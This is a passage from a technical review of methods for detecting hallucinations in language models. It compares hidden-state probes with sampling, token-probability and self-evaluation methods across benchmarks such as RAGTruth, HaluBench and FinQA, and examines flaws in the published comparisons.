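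With Gemma-2 models as observers, F1 reached 0.99 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.97 on XSum. On ContraTales it reached only 0.75, or 0.84 with the largest observer, which has 27 billion parameters. If half the stories contain a contradiction, flagging every story would score 0.67, so the ContraTales result is modest. The news results are less informative than they look because every error was planted, which O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge may inflate the scores. A probe trained on one news collection also worked well on the other, but the errors in both were produced with the same instructions, so the probe could have learned patterns specific to that prompt.

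O'Neill and colleagues then added the probe's weight vector to Gemma-2-2B's hidden states as the model began to summarise news. When they pushed the states strongly towards "hallucinated", GPT-4.1 judged 86% of the summaries to be hallucinated. With an equally strong push the other way, the rate was 35%, but the repetition rate rose to 84%. Repetitive passages also scored lowest when they ran a Gemma-2-9B probe over a million passages of unrelated text. The direction may therefore partly track whether text repeats what came before it. That would help the probe on summaries, where copying the source is safe, but make it less accurate on faithful paraphrases.

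### Natural errors from six writers

*Grounding Probes*, published in October 2026, tests observers on errors that models made unprompted in RAGTruth, a collection of nearly 18,000 answers in which human annotators marked the unsupported words. GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2 wrote the answers, which cover question answering, summaries and descriptions of structured data. An answer counts as hallucinated if it contains any marked span. The paper trains its observers on 15,090 answers and tests them on 2,700. In 2025, O'Neill and colleagues had published a probe on a model that hadn't written the text, though the *Grounding Probes* team knew of no earlier work of this kind.

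The probe averages the observer's hidden states over the answer's tokens at a layer near the middle. It leaves out the source's tokens, which faithful and unfaithful answers to the same prompt share. In a trial on 5,000 training answers, this average gave an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.80, depending on the observer, compared with 0.63 to 0.70 for the second-to-last token alone. Using the final layer instead of the middle one lowered the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.08.

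Next, the method reduces each average to 512 numbers, keeping the directions in which hidden states vary most, and fits a logistic regression. Without the reduction, the probe on the 14B observer fitted its training answers almost perfectly (0.9995) but scored only 0.80 on the test. A stronger penalty on large weights worked slightly better than the reduction, scoring 0.886 to 0.900 on the test.

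With the reduction, the four observers scored between 0.879 and 0.894, so a 3B model did almost as well as a 14B one. Pooling the three tasks inflates these figures, because their hallucination rates range from 18% to 64% and a detector that recognised only the task would score about 0.73. Within single tasks, the 14B observer still scored 0.88 on data descriptions, 0.86 on questions and 0.84 on summaries. Answer length explains little of the performance, since comparing only answers of similar length lowered the pooled score from 0.894 to 0.881.

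All six writers appear in the training data, so the paper tested unfamiliar writers separately. It removed one writer at a time from training, kept the amount of training data equal, and tested on the removed writer. The average AUROC rose by 0.002 to 0.004. However, all six models had answered the same 2,514 prompts, so the training data still included the test sources, paired with other models' answers. When the test prompts were also removed from training, AUROC fell by 0.003, with an interval from −0.018 to +0.013 across writers. The loss on a new writer is therefore probably no more than about 0.02, at least for writers like these. All six date from 2023, and newer models may make subtler mistakes.

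F1 is much lower when the writer rarely hallucinates. At the default threshold of 0.5, the 14B observer's F1 was 0.76 over all writers but about 0.40 on GPT-4 and on GPT-3.5-turbo, which hallucinated in 9.3% and 10.2% of their answers. The low error rate alone could account for most of this drop. For example, a probe that caught 25 of GPT-4's 42 hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 57 of its other 408 would have an F1 of 0.40. With the same recall and false-positive rate, its F1 would be 0.69 on a writer that hallucinated in half its answers. AUROC was also lower on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo (0.81 and 0.82). A business checking a model that rarely hallucinates will probably see an F1 closer to the GPT-4 result.

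Anyone willing to run a second model can also fine-tune it to judge answers directly. Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIN*, compared the two approaches using Qwen3-4B on RAGTruth, which has 15,000 labels. The best probe for each task scored between 0.828 and 0.880, and the fine-tuned judge scored between 0.918 and 0.935. The judge also scored higher on answers that Qwen3-4B had written itself (0.870 against 0.784), so reading another model's text doesn't explain the gap. They recommend observer probes when labels are scarce and trained judges when there are plenty.

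### Whose knowledge the probe uses

Obeso and colleagues tested probes on a second model that had no source to compare the text against, which is harder than checking with the source available. They trained a LoRA probe for each of five models on that model's own answers, then used it to score the other four models' answers. AUROC was typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B also performed about equally well, within 0.02, whether it was trained on that model's own answers or on Llama-3.1-8B's.

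When a model writes a date, it may assign nearly equal probability to 1997 and 1998. Its hidden states can contain that uncertainty, but the finished text shows only "1997", so a second model reading the text can't recover it. The second model may still have learned the correct date, or its hidden states may reflect that the event is obscure, which would make most models uncertain. Probes perform only slightly worse on the second model's hidden states than on the original model's, which suggests that they rely heavily on what the second model has learned and on how obscure the detail is.

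Two results fit this explanation. Probes on larger models did better regardless of which model generated the text, and every probe did worse on text from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that larger models generate correct facts that smaller reading models can't verify. But larger reading models also had more adapter weights to train, which may explain part of their advantage.

The loss of 0.02 to 0.04 doesn't isolate the value of the uncertainty information in the writer's hidden states, because it also depends on how the two models' knowledge compares. A reader that has more knowledge than the writer can make up for lacking that information, while one with less is at a further disadvantage. The reader is likely to have less in practice, when a small open model checks a large closed one, and its probe may flag true but obscure details as hallucinations. Supplying a source reduces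 this problem, which may be why the reader's size mattered so little on RAGTruth.

Reading a second model is a bigger problem for detectors that try to measure the writer's uncertainty. A semantic entropy probe on the second model would predict how much that model's answers vary, not how much the writer's do. Parchiev and colleagues leave uncertainty scores out of their RAGTruth comparison because a second model's uncertainty matches the original writer's poorly. In *Mycelium*, a study of how benchmarks shape detection scores, Belikova and Rykov (2026) classify hidden-state probes as transferable to a second model, entropy probes as partly transferable, and direct uncertainty scores as not transferable. They also ask researchers to state when a detector reads a model other than the writer.

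### Conflicting results on RAGTruth

Hussain and Kantarcioglu report in *PARALLAX* that all 22 of their detection methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, and they call it an unsolved benchmark for detectors that read hidden states. But their own results table includes scores outside that range, with 0.78 for a method based on the variance of hidden states and 0.39 for another method. Other work on the same collection reported much better detection, including *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which first converts hidden states into a large set of features, few of them active at once.

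| Work | Model whose states it read | Among RAGTruth's writers? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Llama-3.3-70B | No | 0.39 to 0.78 |
| *Grounding Probes* | Three Qwen2.5 models, Llama 3.1 8B | No | 0.88 to 0.89 |
| Parchiev and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | No | 0.83 to 0.88, by task |
| *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* | Llama 2 7B and 13B | Yes | Above 0.80 |

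Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran all their RAGTruth tests on Llama-3.3-70B. Six other models wrote the dataset's answers, and none of them is among the 12 models in the study. Because Hussain and Kantarcioglu didn't read the hidden states of the models that wrote the answers, their results can't show that those states lack information about unsupported text.

It is also unclear which answers they used. They describe RAGTruth as a test in which the model responds freely, but its expert labels are for the original answers. If they fed those answers to Llama-3.3-70B, they ran an observer experiment, and the result conflicts directly with *Grounding Probes*. If Llama-3.3-70B wrote new answers and they kept the old labels, the labels don't describe the new answers, and no probe could learn from them which of those answers are unsupported.

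Sample size accounts for some of the difference. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 answers and say they held out a fifth for testing. With about 100 test answers, a detector that guessed at random would usually score between 0.38 and 0.62, so the small differences they found between methods could easily be due to chance. But noise of that size can't explain a drop from 0.88 to 0.46, the score they report for SAPLMA. An earlier comparison cited in *Grounding Probes* gives SAPLMA 0.803 on answers from a Llama model. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also trained on only about 400 answers, which should lower the scores, although they found on TruthfulQA that 250 labels were nearly enough.

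Pooling does not explain the difference either. One of their probes averages hidden states over the answer's tokens, similar to *Grounding Probes*, and still scored 0.47. This probe uses layers 60% to 80% of the way through the model instead of the middle, but in *Grounding Probes* even using the final layer lowered the score by less than 0.08.

The most puzzling result is that their probes didn't benefit from differences between tasks. If their sample had the same mix of tasks as the full test set, recognising the task would give about 0.73, even with the wrong answers attached to the labels. Either the 500 answers come mostly from one task, or something went wrong when they matched labels to hidden states. The variance method measures how hidden states differ across ten new completions of each prompt. It doesn't use the labelled answer, so its 0.78 may come from recognising which prompts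 tend to cause errors.

Three other teams found useful signals in RAGTruth, two of them with models that had written none of the answers. A fault in this experiment is therefore a more likely explanation than a lack of information in the hidden states.

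## Accuracy and cost against repeated sampling and self-evaluation

A probe needs hidden states, either from the model that wrote the text or from one that reads it afterwards. The main alternatives need only a model's output. They use token probabilities, the variation between repeated answers to the same question, or the model's reply when asked whether its answer is true. In this section, "hallucination" means a false answer or claim, including a wrong figure worked out from a supplied document.

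### How the rivals work

Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the detectors that need the least computation use these probabilities directly. A single token's perplexity is 1 divided by its probability, so a token with a probability of 0.9 scores 1.1 and one with a probability of 0.05 scores 20. Token entropy is −Σ p log p over the whole vocabulary, and is high when many tokens are plausible. Either number can be high even when the model is correct. After "Marie Curie was born in", a model could correctly continue with "Warsaw", "Poland" or "1867", so each may get a probability well below 1.

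Farquhar and colleagues detect hallucinations directly with sampled semantic entropy, which groups about ten answers by meaning and uses the entropy of the groups as the score. Applying this to long text requires choosing what to resample. Obeso and colleagues cut the answer just before each name or date and have the model write ten continuations, each up to twice as long as the original item. This brings back the Marie Curie problem, because "Warsaw", "Poland" and "1867" also differ in meaning. Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, instead split the answer into single claims. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes questions about each claim, the original model answers each question several times, and the claim's score is the average entropy over its questions.

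SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, also samples more answers but compares them with the original one. Hussain and Kantarcioglu sample ten answers and compare them using a language model trained to recognise contradictions. Han and colleagues use the same name for a method without sampling, in which the model judges each claim in the context of its own earlier text, so the "SelfCheckGPT" scores in these two works are for different methods.

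P(True), from Kadavath and colleagues in 2022, is the standard form of self-evaluation. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, a study of financial questions, shows the model its question and answer in a new prompt and asks whether the answer is correct. The score compares the probabilities of two possible first tokens in the reply:

P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

If "True" has a probability of 0.6 and "False" has 0.2, the score is 0.75. Computing it takes one more pass through the model. Kossen and colleagues use a version that takes more compute. Their prompt includes ten worked examples, each with several sampled answers, one answer to judge and the correct verdict. It ends with the new question and ten sampled answers to it. This version needs a few labels and as much sampling as semantic entropy.

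### Scores on the same data

The table shows AUROC scores from three works that tested linear probes against these methods. For token probabilities, it gives the best available score. For the sampling method, Obeso and colleagues used semantic entropy, Wang used agreement among eight extra answers, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu used SelfCheckGPT. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe is SAPLMA.

| Work | Model | Data | Linear probe | Token probabilities | Sampling | P(True) |
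|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeso and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | LongFact | 0.867 | 0.712 | 0.714 | – |
| Obeso and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | HealthBench | 0.873 | 0.647 | 0.604 | – |
| Obeso and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.842 | 0.810 | – |
| Obeso and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | 0.864 | 0.780 | 0.793 | – |
| Obeso and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | LongFact | 0.854 | 0.760 | 0.719 | – |
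| Obeso and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 0.918 | 0.938 | 0.910 | – |
| Obeso and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.845 | 0.782 | 0.852 | – |
| Wang | Qwen3-8B | FinQA | 0.786 | 0.605 | 0.651 | 0.692 |
| Wang | Llama-3.1-8B | FinQA | 0.764 | 0.705 | 0.820 | 0.703 |
| Wang | Gemma-2-9B | FinQA | 0.776 | 0.651 | 0.724 | 0.657 |
| Wang | Qwen3-8B | TAT-QA | 0.732 | 0.649 | 0.689 | 0.725 |
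| Wang | Llama-3.1-8B | TAT-QA | 0.751 | 0.654 | 0.839 | 0.726 |
| Wang | Gemma-2-9B | TAT-QA | 0.733 | 0.588 | 0.770 | 0.696 |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Llama-3.3-70B | TruthfulQA | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Llama-3.3-70B | HaluBench | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

On long answers, the linear probe clearly outperforms both entropy methods. At a 10% false-positive rate on LongFact with the 70B model, it detects 65% of hallucinated items, compared with 39% for semantic entropy and 30% for token entropy.

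Part of this lead could come from training, because the probes were trained on labels from the same annotator that labelled the test answers, while the other methods weren't trained. Obeso and colleagues partly tested this. They first asked each model, in a follow-up question, whether a given sentence from its answer contained a hallucination. The AUROCs were 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers, with the larger model doing better. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on labelled sentences to answer this question, but the scores barely improved. Labels alone therefore don't seem to be enough to match the probes, although Obeso and colleagues concede that a better training format might have helped.

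The methods are closer on short answers. On trivia with Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy beats the linear probe, catching 86% of wrong answers at a 10% false-positive rate, against 76% for the probe. There are few correct ways to word a short trivia answer, so uncertainty about the next token is mostly uncertainty about the fact. The LoRA probe still scores higher than token entropy, at 0.965. Semantic entropy's lead on MATH is only 0.007 on 500 problems, which is well within chance.

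The trivia test also favours sampling in one respect, because it leaves out questions that the model answers inconsistently. On those questions, semantic entropy is high whether an answer is right or wrong.

In Wang's study, agreement among eight answers beats the probe in three of six cases. The results depend mostly on how often a model repeats itself. Qwen3-8B got 30% of the FinQA questions wrong. All eight extra answers agreed with the original for 63% of its wrong answers and 91% of its correct ones, and agreement gives all of these the same score. For a random wrong answer and a random correct one, there are three ways to gain credit towards the AUROC:

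- Only the correct answer is unanimous, so agreement ranks the pair properly: 0.37 × 0.91 = 0.34.
- Both are unanimous, and the tie counts as half: 0.63 × 0.91 ÷ 2 = 0.29.
- Neither is unanimous, which adds at most 0.37 × 0.09 = 0.03.

Agreement therefore can't score above about 0.66 for this model, and it scored 0.651. For Llama-3.1-8B, which was unanimous on only 36% of its answers, the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 0.91.

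Wang also trained a classifier on token probabilities and P(True) together, using the same labels as the probe. On FinQA the probe beat this classifier by 0.08 for Qwen, 0.05 for Gemma and 0.02 for Llama, and on TAT-QA the two were statistically indistinguishable. Without this comparison, the probe's advantage over these signals would have looked larger.

### Unfamiliar questions

Kossen and colleagues compared probes with sampling on datasets the probes had not seen in training. Semantic entropy, P(True) with sampled answers, and the average token probability over ten answers all did better than accuracy probes and semantic entropy probes. Semantic entropy needs no training data, so a new dataset doesn't put it at a disadvantage. P(True) uses a few examples, but its score usually stayed the same when those examples came from a different dataset.

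This seems to conflict with the long-answer results, where the probes also did well on HealthBench, a dataset not used in training. But their training prompts covered medicine, and Obeso and colleagues used the same annotator and similar long answers for training and testing. They also had about 25,000 training examples, while Kossen and colleagues had at most 2,000 and used the weak default penalty that later work improved on. A better probe might have narrowed the gap.

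In Wang's experiments, probes trained on FinQA and tested on TAT-QA, or the reverse, lost 0.07 to 0.16 of AUROC, even though both datasets ask for numbers from company filings. The probes then typically did worse than token probabilities or P(True), which need no retraining. This is the strongest argument for sampling in a product that receives questions of every kind.

### Wrong answers the model repeats

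Wang mainly studies answers that are wrong every time. The models read an excerpt from a filing, reasoned step by step and gave a number. Software then compared that number with the known answer. Wang called an answer confident if all eight extra samples agreed with it. On FinQA, 15% to 23% of confident answers were wrong, depending on the model.

The probe averages the hidden states over the tokens of the answer, two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. Wang kept all questions about the same document on one side of each training split, because ignoring this raised AUROC by up to 0.03. These are the scores for confident FinQA answers only:

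| Model | Confident answers tested (wrong) | Best single output signal | Trained combination | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2,503 (1,137) | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,085 (329) | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2,141 (861) | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

The probe beats the best single signal by 0.13 to 0.15, and the statistical intervals exclude zero. Agreement has no entry because every answer in this group has the same agreement score. On TAT-QA the lead is 0.06 to 0.12, but each model gave only 44 to 74 confident wrong answers, and two of the three intervals include zero.

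Most of the advantage is present before the model starts to answer, so the probe is partly detecting which questions are hard. Wang also trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, and therefore no knowledge of finance. That probe still scored 0.625 on a pilot set of 800 questions, presumably from features of the text such as its length or vocabulary. Llama's score of 0.701 is modest when compared with 0.625 instead of 0.5.

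The probe helped most with answers that used the right figures from the filing but calculated the wrong result, and with answers that had the wrong sign. It scored between 0.70 and 0.81 on these errors, compared with 0.47 to 0.61 for the trained combination of output signals. The gap was smaller when the model had picked the wrong figures.

For a company with human reviewers, the practical gain is moderate. If reviewers check the 20% of Qwen's answers ranked most suspicious, they find 45% of all errors using the probe and 37% using P(True). With a perfect ranking they would find about two-thirds, because 30% of the answers are wrong. For Llama, whose output signals are more informative, they find 38% using the probe and 36% using P(True).

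### Probing one claim at a time

Han and colleagues tested whether a probe could replace repeated sampling on long answers, using models of up to 405 billion parameters. Their procedure differs from reading hidden states as the model writes:

1. The model writes an answer of up to 512 tokens.
2. GPT-4o-mini splits it into single claims and rewrites each one to stand alone, for example by replacing "he" with a name.
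3. A model reads each claim separately, and the probe scores the hidden state at its last token.
4. Software colours the part of the original answer that made the claim.

The probe is either a logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, or XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. XGBoost was only marginally better, and the choice of token mattered much more. On held-out claims from Llama-3.1-8B, the best AUROC was 0.797 at the last token and 0.551 at the first, where the model has not yet processed the claim.

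For each model, Han and colleagues trained probes on 1,500 to 4,500 claims about varied topics and tested them on claims from 30 biographies. The labels came from Wikipedia and web searches. The table shows how well the probes did on three kinds of text.

| Model the probe reads | Its own claims | Claims by Llama 3.1 405B | Claims by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.726 | 0.700 | 0.625 |
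| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.736 | 0.767 | 0.653 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.745 | 0.773 | 0.691 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.708 |

The steady improvement with size in the first column, which Han and colleagues emphasise, is only about 0.015 for every tenfold increase in parameters, and the larger models also had more training claims. The second column is more useful for saving computation. A probe on the 8B model worked at least as well on the 405B model's claims as a probe on the 405B model itself, with about a fiftieth of the computation per token.

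Results on closed models varied more. On human-labelled claims, the 8B probe scored 0.73 for InstructGPT, 0.70 for ChatGPT and 0.63 for PerplexityAI, while a probe on Gemma-2-9B scored between 0.55 and 0.61. A developer would need to test the specific pair of models before relying on such a probe.

In Han and colleagues' charts, their probes beat semantic entropy, P(True) and their version of SelfCheckGPT, and roughly matched the best sampling methods. Those methods sample several more answers, break them into claims, merge the claims that mean the same, and score each claim by its links to the answers that contain it. One of them also asks the model how likely the claim is to be true. Han and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about a hundredth of the computation of such a method with ten samples. They ran semantic entropy on only a fifth of the test claims because it took so much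 computation, which makes its scores less certain than the others.

They attribute the weakness of semantic entropy partly to the questions it uses. "Paris is the capital of France" is easy to turn into a question with one answer, but a claim about someone's influence on a field is not. The model may answer a question about that influence differently each time without being wrong.

The paper also describes the probes as well calibrated for most models, based on a test that discards the lowest-scoring claims and checks whether the rest are more accurate. This test measures how well the probes rank claims, not how well calibrated they are. For the 3B model, choosing which claims to discard by score beat random choice only once more than 70% were discarded.

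### A comparison that sampling cannot win

Sampled semantic entropy gives every supplied answer to a question the same score, whether the answer is right or wrong. If two questions have entropies of 0.3 and 1.2, and each has one right and one wrong supplied answer, there are four ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer has higher entropy in one pair, lower entropy in another, and the same entropy in the other two. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is (1 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.5. It would stay at 0.5 with more questions or more samples.

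Aiersilan's comparison from June 2026 reports that the best probe beats the best sampling method by at least 0.367 in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Two of the sampling methods measured agreement among five answers, one by exact wording and the other by similarity of meaning. The third, INSIDE, measured how widely the model's hidden states varied across ten answers. The problem with this comparison is that the model generated those answers freely, without seeing the supplied answer that the probe was judging.

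The gap is smallest for Mistral-7B on TruthfulQA, where the probe scored 0.908 and the best sampling method scored 0.541. This version of TruthfulQA pairs each question with one right and one wrong answer, so the expected score for sampling is 0.5, and chance could produce 0.541 with 400 items. The test's design therefore fully explains sampling's low score. Across all 12 combinations, 33 of the 36 sampling scores lie between 0.44 and 0.56, about what guessing would give.

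Aiersilan gives the same explanation and expects sampling to do better on answers that models write themselves, but did not test this. The 0.367 therefore measures how well the probe did, and may overstate even that, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu's score based only on the words of the answers reached 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

P(True) and SelfCheckGPT don't have this limitation, because both examine the supplied answer. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests on TruthfulQA, P(True) scored 0.68, fairly close to the probe's 0.75, while SelfCheckGPT averaged only 0.54 across 12 models. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it in its samples, so the samples will contradict the true answer instead of the false one.

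The probe's much larger lead on HaluBench calls for more caution, because differences in wording may explain part of the probe's 0.91 score. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe their words-only score as near chance on this dataset, but their main results table gives it as 0.77.

### Computation, labels and access

A 70B model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, or 140 billion in total. A linear probe on its hidden state multiplies 8,192 pairs of numbers and adds up the results, which takes about 16,000 operations. The model's own work on the token is over 8 million times as much. Here are the approximate additional costs for a 500-token answer, leaving out the tokens of the question:

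| Method | Access needed | Extra operations |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | Token probabilities | Negligible |
| Linear probe on every token | Hidden states | 8 million |
| P(True), single pass | Probability of "True" in the reply | 70 trillion |
| Ten more answers | Text only | 700 trillion |

Delay depends on more than the number of operations. A model can process an existing answer much faster than it can generate one, so P(True) adds less delay than one would expect from its operation count. Ten samples can run in parallel, although they still occupy the hardware. For a probe, software overhead can add more delay than the arithmetic. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that SAPLMA adds 111 milliseconds at test time, far longer than one weighted sum should take.

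Computing semantic entropy on long text can require generating as many tokens as ten full answers, even though each sample is short. The items that Obeso and colleagues labelled had a median length of five tokens, so ten continuations of up to twice that length take up to 100 tokens per item. A 500-token answer with 50 such items would need up to 5,000 tokens, and another model must then compare the continuations.

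Han and colleagues' probe also takes considerable compute. The 70B model's biographies contained about 68 claims each, and GPT-4o-mini has to write these out before they can be read. If a claim takes 15 tokens, reading them all separately means processing about 1,000 tokens, roughly twice the length of the answer. Using a smaller model to read the claims reduces the compute for that step, but not for writing them out.

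Training a probe requires labelled data, a one-time cost that sampling avoids. Han and colleagues paid about $6.60 per 1,000 claims for labels from web search, two-thirds of it for the searches. At that price, labelling 2,000 long answers with 60 claims each would cost around $800, which is cheap for a company. Using web search instead of a probe to check answers would cost about 45 cents for each 68-claim biography. Where software can check answers against known results, as in Wang's study, labelling needs no human annotators.

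Retraining the probe is probably the greater burden. A new version of the model has different hidden states, so the developer has to collect them again and refit the probe, even if the old labelled text is still usable. A new task may also need new labels. Sampling works immediately on a new model or task.

Access to a model can limit which methods are usable, whatever they cost. Closed models can still be checked by sampling, which needs only text, or by running the finished answer through a separate open model and probing its hidden states. Wang rules out sampling because of its cost and considers token probabilities and P(True) the only viable options for closed models, which is too narrow.

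### Which method to use

A developer who runs the model and has a few thousand labelled examples of the kind of text they expect should start with a linear probe. The case for a probe is strongest for long answers, where the other methods do badly, and for models that repeat their mistakes. Token probabilities are worth recording too, because they take almost no extra computation and sometimes work better on short answers. Adding them and P(True) to the probe improved AUROC by 0.01 to 0.03 in five of Wang's six cases.

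Sampling is the better choice for short answers when the questions are unpredictable or there is no labelled data, provided errors are serious enough to justify ten times the computation. A developer can first check how often the model repeats itself, since sampling helps little if eight answers agree on more than 80% of questions, as they did for Qwen3-8B. A developer with access to hidden states but without labels or enough compute for sampling can use a semantic entropy probe, which is less accurate.

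For short answers from a closed model, P(True) is a reasonable compromise when ten samples would cost too much. For long answers, a probe on an open model looks more promising, although the scores on GPT-4o-mini and PerplexityAI were modest. Semantic entropy can't judge text from another source, such as a person's draft, because the method doesn't take that text as input.

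## What the probes pick up and where they stop working

A probe that reaches an AUROC of 0.9 has picked up something in the hidden states that correlates with errors in the test set. The errors it will miss on other text depend on what it has picked up. In this section, "hallucination" means a false answer or statement or, for datasets that supply a source text, an answer that the source does not support.

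### Rival explanations for a high score

Take the invented "Kondo et al. (2017)" from the answer about collagen. If a probe gives it a high score, the hidden state may represent the reference as false. But it may only reflect that several surnames were about equally likely at that point, or that the model has no stored facts about such a paper. Citations on collagen may be something the model usually gets wrong. And if the probe learned from ready-made examples, the reference may simply have the same style as the wrong ones. These signals mostly occur together in ordinary text, so it takes a special experiment to separate them:

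| Possible signal | Separating experiment | Result if the probe depends on this signal alone |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Negate the statements, or give the model a role with false beliefs | The score keeps following the facts |
| Uncertainty | Among answers the model repeats in every sample, compare right and wrong ones | The score falls to chance |
| Familiarity | Compare true and false details about the same person or paper | The score falls to chance |
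| Difficulty | Compare right and wrong answers to the same question | The score falls to chance |
| Wording | Train a classifier on the answer text alone, then retest the probe on answers the model writes itself | The text classifier matches the probe, and the probe's score falls on the new answers |

A probe may combine several signals, so most of these tests show how much of a score one of them accounts for.

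### Wording

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, May 2026) is mainly about wording. They tested 22 detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B with six datasets. They also tested 11 other models, with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, but with only a few of the methods and two of the datasets.

Their own probe, DRIFT, averages the hidden states over the answer's tokens at four layers in the upper part of the model. It takes the difference between each pair of layers and applies a regularised linear classifier to the resulting 49,164 numbers. A simpler version that joined the layers end to end worked about as well. For comparison, they computed a words-only score that measures how much vocabulary two answers share, with more weight on rare words. These are AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

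| Dataset | Words only | DRIFT | SAPLMA | DRIFT, same dataset, in the transfer table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Legal questions | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| RAGTruth | – | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

DRIFT's score fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model wrote fresh answers to the HaluEval questions. On HaluBench, DRIFT and SAPLMA still averaged 0.88 across all 12 models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that flaws in the datasets account for much of the reported progress in hallucination detection, but that supervised probes on the upper layers are the exception.

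The correct and wrong answers in *HaluEval* (2023) differ in wording, so a probe could do well on them by recognising full sentences. The correct answers came from HotpotQA, a question set built on Wikipedia, where most answers are a name or a short phrase. ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers, several at a time, and a filter chose among them. For a question about which city two skyscrapers are in, the wrong answer is "750 7th Avenue and 101 Park Avenue are located in Albany, New York."

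The words-only score is a poor measure of this problem, though. The published formula compares the wrong answer with the correct one, so both answers in a pair get the same score and the AUROC would be 0.5. If Hussain and Kantarcioglu instead compared each answer with the correct one, the correct answer would always match perfectly and the wrong one would not, so the AUROC would be close to 1 on any dataset of pairs. Neither version explains the 0.69 on TruthfulQA. A classifier trained only on the text of single answers would be a better control.

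Hussain and Kantarcioglu also argue that a detector isn't detecting hallucination if it only matches the words-only score. But a probe may not use every available cue. On the legal questions, the words-only score was 0.89, yet both probes were near chance. SAPLMA's 0.54 on HaluEval is similarly odd, since Aiersilan's linear probes were almost perfect on HaluEval questions.

Differences in wording cannot explain the whole drop from 0.96 to 0.62. Using newly generated answers removes the difference in style between ChatGPT and HotpotQA, but it also replaces planted errors with the model's own, which are usually harder to detect. The new answers also need new labels, and any labeling mistakes would lower the score further.

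### How HaluBench got its wrong answers

The case for supervised probes in *PARALLAX* depends on HaluBench, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe as freely generated answers labelled by an automated judge. They also state that words-only scores are at chance on such answers, but they report a words-only score of 0.77 on HaluBench.

Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), in *Lynx*, explain how they built HaluBench, and most of it isn't freely generated. Its roughly 15,000 answers come from three places:

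- About 10,000 come from HaluEval.
- About 4,000 come from four question sets on finance, Covid-19, biomedicine and reading comprehension. Half are the original correct answers, and half are versions that GPT-4o changed as little as possible to make them wrong.
- 900 come from RAGTruth, including 160 hallucinated ones.

Two-thirds of HaluBench is HaluEval, the dataset that Hussain and Kantarcioglu exclude from their conclusions. If their sample of 500 had the same mix, a wording score that reached an AUROC of 0.98 on the HaluEval part and did no better than chance on the rest would have an overall AUROC of about 0.72 to 0.83, depending on how its scores on the two parts compare. The reported 0.77 is in the middle of that range.

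Nomic's *Evaluating LLM Hallucination Benchmarks with Embeddings*, written with HaluBench's maker, Patronus AI, supports the same conclusion. Nomic, a data-mapping company, arranged the answers by meaning, ignoring the questions and sources. Answers with the same label clustered together only in the HaluEval part. The clustering was judged by eye, and Patronus had an interest in finding none in the parts it added. Still, GPT-4o's minimal edits should leave fewer stylistic traces than answers written from scratch.

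The probes scored 0.91, well above the words-only score of 0.77, so they may detect more than wording. But the probes were trained on 400 labelled answers, while the words-only score used no training, so a trained text classifier might close the gap. Two other results are consistent with the probes relying on a simple cue. DRIFT's score on HaluBench hardly improved after the first 20 training labels, and SAPLMA did about as well on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 (0.90) as on Llama-3.3-70B (0.91). Model size may also have made little difference because HaluBench supplies the source, and a small model can check an answer against it.

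The TruthfulQA results are better evidence that a probe can draw on a model's knowledge. SAPLMA scored 0.63 with the same small Gemma and 0.87 with Qwen2.5-72B. Both models processed the same text, so wording alone can't explain the difference. However, larger models also have longer hidden states, which give a probe more to use and may account for some of it.

Most of the wrong answers in HaluBench came from ChatGPT or GPT-4o, not from the model being probed. This also weakens the case against semantic entropy probes, whose score of 0.67 on this dataset looked like their clearest failure on free text.

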